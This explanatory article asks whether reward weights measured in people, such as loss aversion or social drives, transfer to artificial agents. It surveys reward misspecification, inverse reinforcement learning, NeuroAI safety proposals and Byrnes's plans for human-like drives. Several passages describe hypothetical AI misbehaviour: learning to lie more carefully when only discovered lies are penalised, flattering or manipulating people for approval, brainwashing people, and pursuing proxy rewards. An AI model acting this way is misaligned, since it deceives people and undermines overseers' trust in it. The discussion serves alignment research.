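# Do reward weights measured in humans transfer to artificial agents?

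## What is a reward weight, and what does it mean to transfer one?

A reward weight is a number that sets how much one feature of a situation, such as a loss of money, a meal or another person's gain, counts toward a learning agent's reward. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists estimate these weights in people from their choices, movements and brain recordings. Computer scientists choose them for artificial agents, often by hand. Some researchers propose giving artificial agents the weights measured in humans, or the drives behind those weights. Whether this works depends on whether a weight keeps its meaning when the body, the environment and the learning process change.

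The weight people give to losses is a good first example because laboratories have measured it hundreds of times. Researchers usually measure it by offering people a long series of small bets. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 108 people in a brain scanner each considered 256 gambles, each with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. They had four seconds to accept or refuse each gamble. Participants had received 20 shekels in cash beforehand and knew that the experimenters would pick one gamble at random and play it for real money if they had accepted it. In experiments like this, people typically refuse a gamble unless the possible gain is about twice the possible loss. Researchers then fit a model to the answers to estimate a loss weight, the factor by which a loss counts for more than an equal gain.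 *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 of these estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955.

An engineer can copy that figure into a program. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) does this with an artificial trader that buys, sells or holds a single asset. The trader's reward is the change in its portfolio's value, with every fall multiplied by a fixed factor. The paper tests factors of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 on 200 days of simulated prices. Factors of 1.5 and 2 brought no consistent improvement over 1, and factors of 2.5 and 3 did worse.

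We can conclude little about human weights from this experiment. The simulated prices moved at random, so no trading rule could have made money on average, however heavily it weighted losses. He's formulas for cumulative return and reward also use the same symbol, and if the multiplied losses were included in the cumulative return, a larger factor would lower the score even when the trades were identical. The experiment still illustrates the basic procedure, which takes a number fitted to people's answers to one-off questions and uses it in a program that makes a chain of linked decisions.

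### How a reinforcement learner works

He's trader is a reinforcement learner, a program that uses a numerical reward to improve its behaviour by trial and error. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* sets out the standard account, in which time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for the trader, the band the price is in), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The **reward function** is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. The **dynamics** are what each action leads to in a given body and environment. The **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation, and learning means adjusting it to get more reward over the long run.

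The long run needs a definition, and the most common one is a discounted sum:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward of 10 that arrives at the third step counts as 8.1 if γ is 0.9 and as 2.5 if γ is 0.5.

Because the sum includes later rewards, many agents keep a running estimate of the future reward they expect from each situation, called the **value function**. Holding a train ticket brings no reward in itself, but it has a high value if the journey ends somewhere pleasant. The agent corrects its estimates with the **reward prediction error**, which is the reward it has just received, plus the discounted value of its new situation, minus the value it had assigned to the previous one. If it had expected 5, receives 1 and now expects a further 7 after discounting, the error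 is 1 + 7 − 5 = 3, and it raises the old estimate by some fraction of 3.

Models of human choice need one more quantity, since people do not always take the option they value more. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The neural dynamics of loss aversion*, wrote the chance that a person accepts a gamble as

1 / (1 + e^(−τ·d))

where d is the difference in value between the gamble and a sure payment, and τ is the **inverse temperature**, which sets how consistently the person picks the better-valued option. With a difference of one unit, the chance of accepting is 50 percent when τ is 0, 73 percent when τ is 1 and 95 percent when τ is 3. The researcher estimates τ and the weights together, from the same choices. As the primer *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* explains, each fitted parameter is a single number for a whole experimental session. A loss weight is therefore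 a summary of how someone chose that afternoon, with those stakes.

### Reward as a weighted sum

Designers often want several things at once, while the learner needs one number. The common solution is to add the features up:

r = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, something the designer can measure, and each w is its reward weight. Reward functions for self-driving cars typically take this form, with terms such as safety, efficiency and comfort, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). One of the terms can be an **intrinsic reward**, which the agent generates for itself, for instance whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that the intrinsic reward and the task reward are usually combined in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to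 one.

To see what a weight does, take an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. Let f₁ be the gain, with a weight of 1, and let f₂ be the loss, written as a negative number, with weight w₂. The average reward of each choice is then:

- Refuse: 0
- Accept, with w₂ = 1: ½ × 150 − ½ × 1 × 100 = +25
- Accept, with w₂ = 2: ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25

The best action switches from accepting to refusing, and nothing has changed except one weight. The switch comes at w₂ = 1.5.

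Only the ratio between the weights matters, because doubling both would double every total and leave the choice unchanged. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that if a set of preferences meets five consistency conditions, some reward function represents it, and that function is unique only up to a positive scale factor. For someone who chooses noisily, doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling the inverse temperature, so Nie and colleagues had to fix the inverse temperature at 1 in a model that left every weight free. A human loss weight of 2 is therefore relative to the weight on gains. If an agent's reward also contains terms for trading costs or risk, it needs the human weights for those relative to gains as well.

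### Number, form and process

An engineer who wants a "human" reward could borrow the measured weight, the form of the equation it appears in, or the process by which people come to value things.

The number he borrowed depends on the model that produced it. Nie and colleagues, for example, had 26 university students choose between gambles and sure payments ranging from −20 to +20 yuan, then fitted two models to the same choices. One follows prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, in which every loss counts more than an equal gain. It gave a mean loss weight of 1.73. The other gives losses a separate weight only when they appear inside a gamble. Its mean was 1.36, with an interval reaching down to 0.99, so under this model the group may hardly have been loss averse. An agent with a loss weight of 1.36 would accept the gamble above, for an average reward of +7,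 but one with a weight of 1.73 would refuse it, because accepting would bring an average of −11.5.

That comparison understates the problem, because the prospect-theory model also raises each sum of money to a power before applying the loss weight. If the power were 0.8, a person with a loss weight of 1.73 would require a gain 1.98 times the loss. An agent built with the same loss weight but without the power would accept any gain above 1.73 times the loss, so it would take some bets the person would refuse.

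Borrowing the form means keeping the rule "losses count more than gains" and choosing whatever weights suit the task. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) tests a range of weights in pairs of agents that learn side by side. When losses outweighed gains, the pairs settled into taking turns more often and after fewer episodes. Some pairs were still tying when the runs ended, perhaps only because the runs were too short. The turn-taking result holds whether people weigh losses 1.4 times or twice as much as gains. But there is no particular reason to think an agent built this way weighs losses as people do.

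The process is the hardest to transfer and the least scientifically settled. In Nie and colleagues' second model, a gain and a loss that appear together compete for limited attention, and loss aversion arises because the loss tends to get more of it. This model predicted the choices of 19 of the 26 students better than prospect theory did. Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields also supported the model. The more loss-averse half of the group represented the loss more strongly from about one to two seconds after a gamble appeared, when it was no longer on the screen, while both halves processed gains alike. The sample is small, and the experimenters did not manipulate attention, so attention's causal role remains a conjecture.

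But if the conjecture is right, the engineer would build limited attention into the agent and let the loss weight emerge from it. A loss that arrived alone would then count no more than a gain that arrived alone. Since a trader's daily profit or loss does arrive alone, an agent with limited attention might not double any of the losses in He's program, whereas copying the human loss weight would double all of them.

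Another candidate process, decision by sampling, raises a similar difficulty. In this theory, which underlies *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, people judge a loss by its rank among the losses they remember, and a gain by its rank among remembered gains. The paper's experiments produced loss aversion, loss neutrality or the reverse of loss aversion just by changing the range of sums on offer. An agent that valued things this way would have no fixed loss weight to set.

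### Distortion, and two standards for judging a transfer

A **distortion** is a change, unintended by the designer, in which behaviour the reward favours or which goals the agent learns. An agent's goals are what it pursues after training, which can differ from its reward function. Distortions can occur without borrowed weights. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine published reward functions for driving, one of them from a racing game. They compared the total reward for a trip that ends in a crash halfway with the total for staying parked, and seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher total. Researchers from eight driving studies also told them how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight studies, they had written a linear sum and then adjusted its weights or features by hand until the agent drove acceptably.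 A weight on collisions that looks like a judgement about safety may therefore partly be an adjustment to one learning algorithm.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use "misweighting" for a reward that has the right features in the wrong proportions. In their traffic simulation, too small a penalty on lane changes made performance on the designers' true objective fall sharply once the agent's neural network passed a certain size, but too small a penalty on acceleration did not. It would be hard to guess from the weights alone which mistake would cause the drop.

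People's own weights may carry a subtler error, because people can treat something as good in itself when it is only useful. A high weight on money, for example, may really reflect its value, in the technical sense of what it will lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines reward functions that mix reward and value even slightly. In its main example, the agent can collect a very large reward at the true goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can collect another. It can also collect a small reward continuously by staying at the intermediate step. This gives a higher average reward, so the best policy is to stay there and never reach the goal.

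A transfer can be judged by whether the agent still serves its designer's objective or by whether it acts as the people measured would want. Bowling and colleagues draw a related distinction between an agent's own goals and the goals of a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. Human measurement adds another party, the people in the laboratory. For example, an agent with a loss weight of 2 refuses the earlier gamble of 150 against 100, giving up 25 on average each time. The transfer has then failed for an investment firm that wants profit, but succeeded for a client who would have refused too.

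He judged the trader by the designer's standard, using raw and risk-adjusted returns. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) comes closer to using people's own standard. It builds prospect theory into the agent's objective, and in two test environments the agents behaved more like a human user than an ordinary learner did. But behaving like people is only a stand-in for doing what they want, since a client who turns down good gambles may still prefer a broker who takes them.

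The measured weight also depends on which people are studied. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,000 people in three representative samples of the US population and found that around half were loss tolerant, meaning that they would accept gambles that include a possible loss and lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and laboratory volunteers, had found that 70 to 90 percent of participants were loss averse. An agent with a loss weight of 2 would therefore match those participants much better than it would match the US population.

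By either standard, a transfer can go wrong in four ways:

- The data never pinned the weight down, because other values explain the same behaviour equally well, a familiar trouble in inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour).
- The body or environment differs, as it did even between groups of people in *Losing my loss aversion*, where the median loss weight was 1.54 when gains covered the wider range and 0.94 when losses did.
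- The learner differs, so that the same reward function produces another policy or another goal, as it did when Pan and colleagues enlarged their networks.
- The weight encodes an error, such as a habit of prizing the means above the end, and the agent pursues the error more single-mindedly than any person would.

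## Why would anyone take an AI's reward from people?

Designers who write a reward by hand have little to check it against. The driving researchers whom Knox and colleagues questioned had adjusted their rewards until the car drove acceptably, which tests a reward only in situations the car has already been in. Human rewards have been tested more thoroughly. Most people explore, cooperate and pursue their own interests without doing catastrophic harm, often in surroundings their ancestors never encountered. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) therefore propose working out the brain's rewards and giving some of them to machines.

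The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a very capable AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, people included, into paperclips. Rewards modelled on human ones might stop it in several ways. An agent with a prosocial reward would avoid causing suffering. An agent that found safe exploration rewarding would avoid large, irreversible changes even if it had misunderstood its instructions. An agent with a homeostatic drive, which weakens as it is satisfied, would find each further paperclip less rewarding.

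How much protection this gives depends on the weights. If each paperclip is worth 1 and killing a person carries a penalty of 1 million, an agent that receives the full reward for every paperclip will kill someone to get a million and one of them. If the reward instead shrinks by a tenth with each paperclip, any number of paperclips is worth less than 10 in total, so the penalty always outweighs them.

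### A rule that any hardware can run

Mineault and colleagues take their framework from Richards and colleagues (2019), who describe a neural network, living or artificial, by its architecture, its learning rule and its loss function. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. In reinforcement learning the reward function plays the same role, except that training raises the reward. The architecture and the learning rule can depend heavily on whether the network is made of cells or chips, but a researcher can write down the loss function without mentioning either.

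If so, researchers could infer the brain's reward functions, screen them, and install the useful ones while leaving out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mineault and colleagues also cite an argument that transfer at this level generalises better than copying behaviour. That is plausible, since an agent that has only copied people has little guidance in situations no person has faced, whereas a reward function can still rank the outcomes. But a rule that any hardware can run may not have the same effect on all hardware. When Pan and colleagues enlarged the network in their traffic simulation, the same reward began to produce much worse driving.

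The screening matters because, as Mineault and colleagues acknowledge, humans wage war, favour their own family and group, and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of a brain would do these things too. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not solve the problem, because a copy with different experiences could turn out differently, as identical twins do. They turn instead to Sarma and Hay, who divide human values into those shared with other mammals, those that come from human cognition, and those produced by social and cultural evolution. Understanding each part separately might let designers build an AI whose values are compatible with human ones without repeating human biases. Mineault and colleagues add that the best values for an AI may not be human ones. Two parties that want the same things tend to compete for them, so it may be safer for an AI to fill a different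 role.

### Inferring the reward from the brain

The brain's innate rewards are harder to write down than the single sum in a textbook. Mineault and colleagues describe separate drives for food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition, whose strength changes with the state of the body and the stage of life. Much of what people work for is not innately rewarding. Money probably becomes rewarding because it leads to food and other goods, though how this happens is still speculative. If so, the loss weights that psychologists estimate from gambles describe something people have learned on top of their innate rewards.

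The survey proposes three ways to work out the reward function, one of which is to trace the brain's wiring. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own singing with that memory as it practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a note comes out better than expected and fall quiet when it comes out worse. Researchers have found the brain areas that make the comparison, so this is a rare case in which they can see how a learned standard becomes a reward. Doing the same for other rewards would probably mean studying fruit flies and mice, for which the best tools exist, and combining brain maps with large genetic studies.

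Another is to work backwards from the reward prediction error, which dopamine neurons appear to signal. Solving its definition for the reward gives:

reward = error − discounted new value + old value

In the earlier example, where the agent had expected 5 and then expected a further 7, an error of 3 means it received a reward of 3 − 7 + 5 = 1. But a recording of dopamine neurons gives at most the error, so the researcher has to get the two expected values from somewhere else. Dopamine signals also differ between neurons and change with the animal's internal state.

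The remaining way is inverse reinforcement learning. Several studies have used it on animals and people, then compared the inferred rewards with brain activity. Mineault and colleagues propose using brain data in the inference itself, to help choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

The survey lists that ambiguity first among the obstacles, and a related method shows how serious it can be. Researchers train artificial networks on different objectives and check which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. Scores on Brain-Score, which ranks vision models by their resemblance to the brain, had barely moved in six years.

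The other obstacles are practical. Human rewards depend on context and change over time. Inverse reinforcement learning works only on small problems, and its assumptions about people's choices probably do not hold. Outside songbirds, flies and some rodent behaviours, there are few data on innate rewards or how learned rewards develop from them. Most experiments on reward in people use tasks that isolate a single mechanism, such as a choice between two gambling machines. Researchers also have few tools for tracing how genes build the circuits that produce rewards. The plan to screen out aggression depends on overcoming these obstacles, because an engineer must separate a drive from the others before removing it.

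### Byrnes's plan to edit and install the drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, would not copy most of the adult brain into an AI. In his model, roughly 96 percent of the brain, including the cortex, is a learning subsystem that acquires its contents from scratch during life. Genes specify most of the rest, a steering subsystem centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem that supplies the rewards. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes traces all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to these innate rewards. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, endorses this picture.

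Byrnes therefore wants to find the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling, edit them and install them in a hypothetical AI that learns the way the brain does. He expects such an AI to use a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Because he would be copying a process, he would have no use for a loss weight measured in adults. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and if humans cannot, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. Much depends on how human-like the AI would be, and Byrnes points out that it would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might not lead to the same behaviour.

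In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes also argues that human social drives respond to thoughts as well as actions, whereas almost all rewards in AI research depend on what the agent visibly does. A trainer can penalise only the lies that come to light, so a capable agent may learn to lie more carefully. To illustrate how compassion responds to thoughts, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that will vaporise a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but he would refuse because thinking about the aliens' deaths would itself be painful. To give an AI a reward of this kind, engineers would have to compute it partly from the AI's internal representations.

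Byrnes attributes most of the relevant human behaviour to what he calls the "compassion / spite circuit". It consists of a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus whose existence, as he writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), is still a hypothesis. The circuit produces four rewards, depending on whether someone is a friend or an enemy and on where that person's attention is:

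| | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about how the other person feels | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good |
| The other person is thinking about you | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of you | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

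Byrnes would keep the friend column and drop the enemy column. The simplest way is to fix the setting that marks people as friends or enemies to "friend". He expects the AI would still act against bullies out of sympathy for their victims. In his theory, though, people sympathise by briefly simulating what another person feels, and an AI that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly. It might then need a little spite, perhaps only during training. He has raised a similar worry about jealousy, which may come from the same innate reactions as the sense of fairness.

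He sees little use in copying other social drives, such as love, play and loneliness, but he thinks an AI needs both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. With Sympathy Reward alone, a powerful AI might put everyone on a heroin drip because that would produce a great deal of pleasure. Approval Reward adds pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to live up to social norms. But with only the cruder side of Approval Reward, an AI might brainwash people into admiring it.

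Byrnes reasons that Sympathy Reward will overwhelm everything else if it is strong enough and do nothing if it is weak enough, so some range of weights in between should work. He does not know where that range is. He notes that people differ in the strength of their innate drives and that either extreme tends to cause serious psychological trouble, so finding the right settings would take trial and error. Even then, the settings might fail outside the test environment. For instance, an AI could come to feel compassion for other AIs and none for people.

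Byrnes's current favourite plan adds a non-social drive, an innate dislike of confusion. Any capable agent will try to avoid confusion because it gets in the way of its goals, but he suspects that combining this innate dislike with Approval Reward could produce something more useful. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers and becomes proud of being one. Similarly, an AI that loved understanding might admire clear and honest thinkers and become proud of its own honesty. Byrnes trusts this more than rewarding an AI for pleasing particular people, because an AI can more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest.

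To install the drives, engineers would first have to find and label the AI's concepts of human emotions, probably by examining its learned model of the world. They would use face and speech detectors to make sure the AI applied these concepts to people. The AI would then need experiences that trigger the rewards, such as watching videos of people and being praised for its work in conversation. Unlike parents, the engineers could choose whose approval the AI wanted.

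Byrnes is not confident that any of this would work. The drives might attach to the wrong beings, and the wish for approval might restrain people only because they have a realistic chance of getting caught, which a far more powerful AI would not have. He told a reader of his 2025 essay that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would fail in such an AI. He writes of the favourite plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

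*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI's motives need to resemble human ones. It argues that they need only produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, and can be quite unlike ours. The essay concedes that some standard worries remain, such as an AI with long-term aims finding a harmful plan that its scruples happen to allow. Byrnes prefers the human template partly because experience with people helps designers guess what could go wrong, though that experience becomes a less reliable guide as the AI becomes less like a person.

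### Would a high-reward life be a good one?

Byrnes is concerned with what an AI with human drives would do to other people, while the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether human rewards are good for the people who have them. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) considers an AI that learns what a person values and tries to make their life score well by those values. Its basic test is that a set of values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

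Butlin judges what is good using a philosophers' list that includes pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. He also discusses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like, though nothing they experience is real. Many philosophers think life in the machine would not be good, so Butlin warns that we should be suspicious of any target that gives it a high score.

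Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate tendency to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. Ice cream, books and particular friendships are not part of the reward function, because people have to learn to value them. Butlin regards the innate responses as a person's most fundamental values, from which the others develop according to circumstances.

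A life that scored highly on this function would plausibly be a good one. It would contain plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if only real friendships and family ties bring a lot of social reward, good relationships. Psychologists have also found that people want to learn, explore, play and reach goals for their own sake, and some researchers explain part of this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also include acquiring knowledge and developing one's abilities.

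Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism:

- In the standard theory, reward reaches the agent from outside. Barto treats the learning agent as something inside the mind that receives signals from the rest of the brain. On that view, someone could have a high-reward life by having an electrode stimulate the right spot.
- Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, then any pleasant enough life scores highly, including a life in the experience machine. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of it, this does not follow.
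- People may not have a single reward function. The brain appears to learn values through several systems, which might use different rewards, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether.

The first of these most weakens the optimistic case, which assumes that only real friends can provide the reward. If the signal is what counts, a convincing imitation of friendship could produce just as much reward. The third is a problem for anyone who wants to copy human rewards, including Mineault and colleagues. Several drives can feed into one sum, each with its own weight, but if several learning systems each have their own reward function, there may be no single sum to copy.

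### Having human rewards, or serving people who have them

The proposals differ in whether the AI would have human rewards itself or learn what people value. An AI with a human reward for food would try to get food for itself, while one that has learned how much a person values food would cook that person dinner without needing an appetite. Mineault and colleagues mostly want agents to have human-like rewards, after screening, and Byrnes wants this too. Butlin's test is for an AI that learns a person's values in order to serve them, a proposal he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

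Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, develops a version of this second idea, arguing that an AI cannot simply infer people's values from their choices. In one test, children receive the treats on whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they know this rule. A program that took their choices at face value would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Drug addicts can likewise want a drug while wishing they did not.

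Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that have become associated with reward, so that people feel good or bad about them. In reinforcement learning terms, these feelings express the brain's value function. An AI could therefore map what a person finds rewarding, work out how that person feels about various concepts, and use this to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about a possible future, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it.

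That last step faces the same objection as Butlin's electrode, because the most rewarding future might be one in which the AI had rewired the person's brain. Sotala answers that the AI should judge its actions by the person's present values, so it may not rewire the brain of someone who would not approve. This is a safeguard if the AI predicts people's reactions accurately, but it would fail if people could be talked into approving of almost anything. Sotala would even let the AI nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided their existing values allow it. He also concedes that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that the brain may have several learning systems, which also worries Butlin.

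*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes learning about people's values more directly by recording their brains while they read a model's output. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and brain recordings could add to those ratings. Signs of reward would count in an answer's favour and signs of negative emotion against it, and eye tracking could show which part of the answer caused the reaction. This would teach a model which outputs people respond well to, without giving it their drives. But an answer can feel good and be wrong. Byrnes similarly objects that AI assistants will flatter people if they seek immediate approval and manipulate them if they seek eventual approval.

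His own Sympathy Reward falls between the two approaches, since the AI would have its own reward but receive it when other people were happy. In most cases, though, the choice of approach determines how a measured weight is used. An AI investment adviser with a loss weight of 2 in its own reward function will turn down the earlier gamble of 150 against 100 for any client. An adviser that has merely learned that one client has a loss weight of 2 can treat this as a fact about the client, and ask whether the client would rather have taken the bet.

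## What does a reward weight measured in a person identify?

An investment adviser needs a correct measurement of a client's loss weight, whether it copies the weight or merely knows it. Researchers infer the weight by observing what people choose, assuming a rule that turns preferences into choices, and finding the weight that makes the observed choices most likely. Often several weights fit equally well, and statisticians then say the weight is not **identifiable**.

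### From choices to a weight

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options that are equally good for them, except that one also helps a stranger. Over 100 choices they pick the kinder option 73 times. To estimate their weight on kindness, a researcher gives the kind option a reward of w and the other a reward of 0, then assumes that the person follows the softmax rule, the formula that Nie and colleagues used for gambles:

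p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ·w))

Here p is the chance of a kind choice and τ is the inverse temperature. The next step is to write the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under the model:

p^73 × (1 − p)^27

The researcher then looks for the weight that maximizes this number. The table compares four candidates, with τ set to 1 for now. It uses the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same weight and avoids very small numbers.

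| Weight on kindness | Predicted share of kind choices | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −60.9 |
| 1 | 73% | −58.3 |
| 2 | 88% | −66.7 |

The best weight is almost exactly 1. An experiment on loss aversion works the same way, except that the stakes vary between gambles.

Many real choices also affect later ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists and computer scientists handle this. The softmax rule then compares the long-run value of each action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For every candidate weight, the researcher solves the whole decision problem, calculates the probability of each action the person took, and multiplies those probabilities together. Economists use the results to predict behaviour in conditions nobody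 has observed. One study estimated Danish drivers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then used them to simulate other tax rates.

In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to mice in a maze. They fit the long-run values to the animals' movements, then subtract the discounted future value to get the immediate reward. In a simulated grid with nine tasks, they could compare the recovered rewards with the ones they had set, but this check isn't possible for real mice or people.

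### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists arrived at the same estimate from a different starting point. Many reward functions explain any given behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything explains all behaviour, since it makes no action better than any other. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a way to choose among these explanations.

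It first counts how much of each feature the person collects, which in the example is 0.73 kind acts per choice. It then picks the most random policy (the one with the highest entropy) among those that would collect the same amount on average. Suppose the person also had a second unkind option, identical to the first. Many policies would still choose the kind option 73 percent of the time, including one that never picked the new option. The most random of these splits the remaining 27 percent equally between the two unkind options, because the feature count gives no reason to favour either.

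The policy that solves this problem always has the softmax form, and the reward weights are the values that make its feature counts match the person's. The algorithm starts with a guess and corrects it. With a weight of 0, the model makes a kind choice 50 percent of the time. The person does so 73 percent of the time, so the algorithm raises the weight until the rates match, at a weight of about 1. Rawat and Rust explain that the gap between these rates is also the slope of the log-likelihood, so the two methods follow the same gradient and reach the same weight.

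The method predicts behaviour well. Ziebart's group used it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out routes. Researchers at Google later fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

But good predictions are weak evidence that the weights are right. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the researcher uses the logarithm of how often the person chooses each action as the reward. This always fits perfectly. In the example it gives the kind option −0.31 and the unkind option −1.31, and the difference of 1 is the same as before. But when choices have later consequences, this reward also includes the value the person expects from them. If someone helps a colleague only because they expect a favour in return, this reward makes it look as if they enjoy the help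 itself. The mistake would show in the predictions only if helping stopped leading to favours.

### A strong preference or a steady hand

The estimate of 1 depended on setting τ to 1. The formula for p contains the weight and the inverse temperature only as a product, so a weight of 0.5 with an inverse temperature of 2 also predicts 73 percent, as does a weight of 0.1 with an inverse temperature of 10. The choices therefore can't distinguish a person who cares a lot and chooses erratically from one who cares a little and chooses consistently. A million more choices of this kind would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

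The difference matters when an engineer puts the weight into an agent with other rewards. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 for choosing the unkind option, perhaps because it saves time, and has an inverse temperature of 50, so it almost always takes the option with the higher reward.

| Explanation of the 73% | Agent's reward for the kind option | Agent's reward for the unkind option | What the agent does |
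|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, inverse temperature 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Acts kindly over 99.9% of the time |
| Weight 0.5, inverse temperature 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Acts kindly less than once in a million choices |

Nothing in the 100 choices favours either row.

A better experiment could separate the weight on kindness from the inverse temperature. If the researcher paid the person 0.8 units of money for each unkind choice, someone with a weight of 1 and an inverse temperature of 1 would be kind 55 percent of the time, while someone with a weight of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 2 would be kind only 35 percent of the time. This works because the researcher has fixed the weight on money at 1 and is measuring kindness against it. The experiment therefore identifies an exchange rate between kindness and money. The engineer still has to decide how much money a unit of the agent's task reward is worth,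 and no experiment on people can settle that.

Researchers divide the product of reward weight and inverse temperature in different ways, even when they have the same data. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits two families of models to a task in which people learn from wins and losses, one with an inverse temperature and the other with a sensitivity parameter that scales how much each outcome counts. If the learned values start at zero, doubling the sensitivity has the same effect on choices as doubling the inverse temperature. The same participant could therefore be described as inconsistent in one article and as indifferent to rewards in another. Some of the models also have separate inverse temperatures for wins and losses, so one researcher could attribute to noise a difference that another would report as a loss weight.

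Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. In the economists' models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their reasons. An older Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the same variation as mistakes. An agent that is always kind does what the person was trying to do if the 27 unkind choices were mistakes, but it ignores the person's reasons if there were any, such as a stranger having just been rude.

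### What people want and how badly they pursue it

The softmax rule allows only for random errors, but people also err systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They describe a person as a reward function plus a **planner**, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the person's skills, biases and lapses of memory. They suppose that the observer knows the full policy, and so can predict what the person would do in any situation.

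Even then, the observer learns nothing about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy regardless. Consider a woman who always gives up her seat on the bus to older passengers. An observer could explain this in at least three ways:

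- She wants older people to be comfortable and acts sensibly on that wish.
- She wants older people to stand, but always does the opposite of what would serve her aims.
- She wants nothing at all, and gives up her seat out of pure habit.

Each explanation fits everything she will ever do, so watching her in more places would not help distinguish them, although it can resolve some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning.

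Preferring the simplest explanation barely helps to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward. Any complete explanation has to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The pure-habit explanation only adds a line to that program setting the reward to zero, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with a minus sign added to the reward and another to the planner, so its program is almost the same length as the sensible one's.

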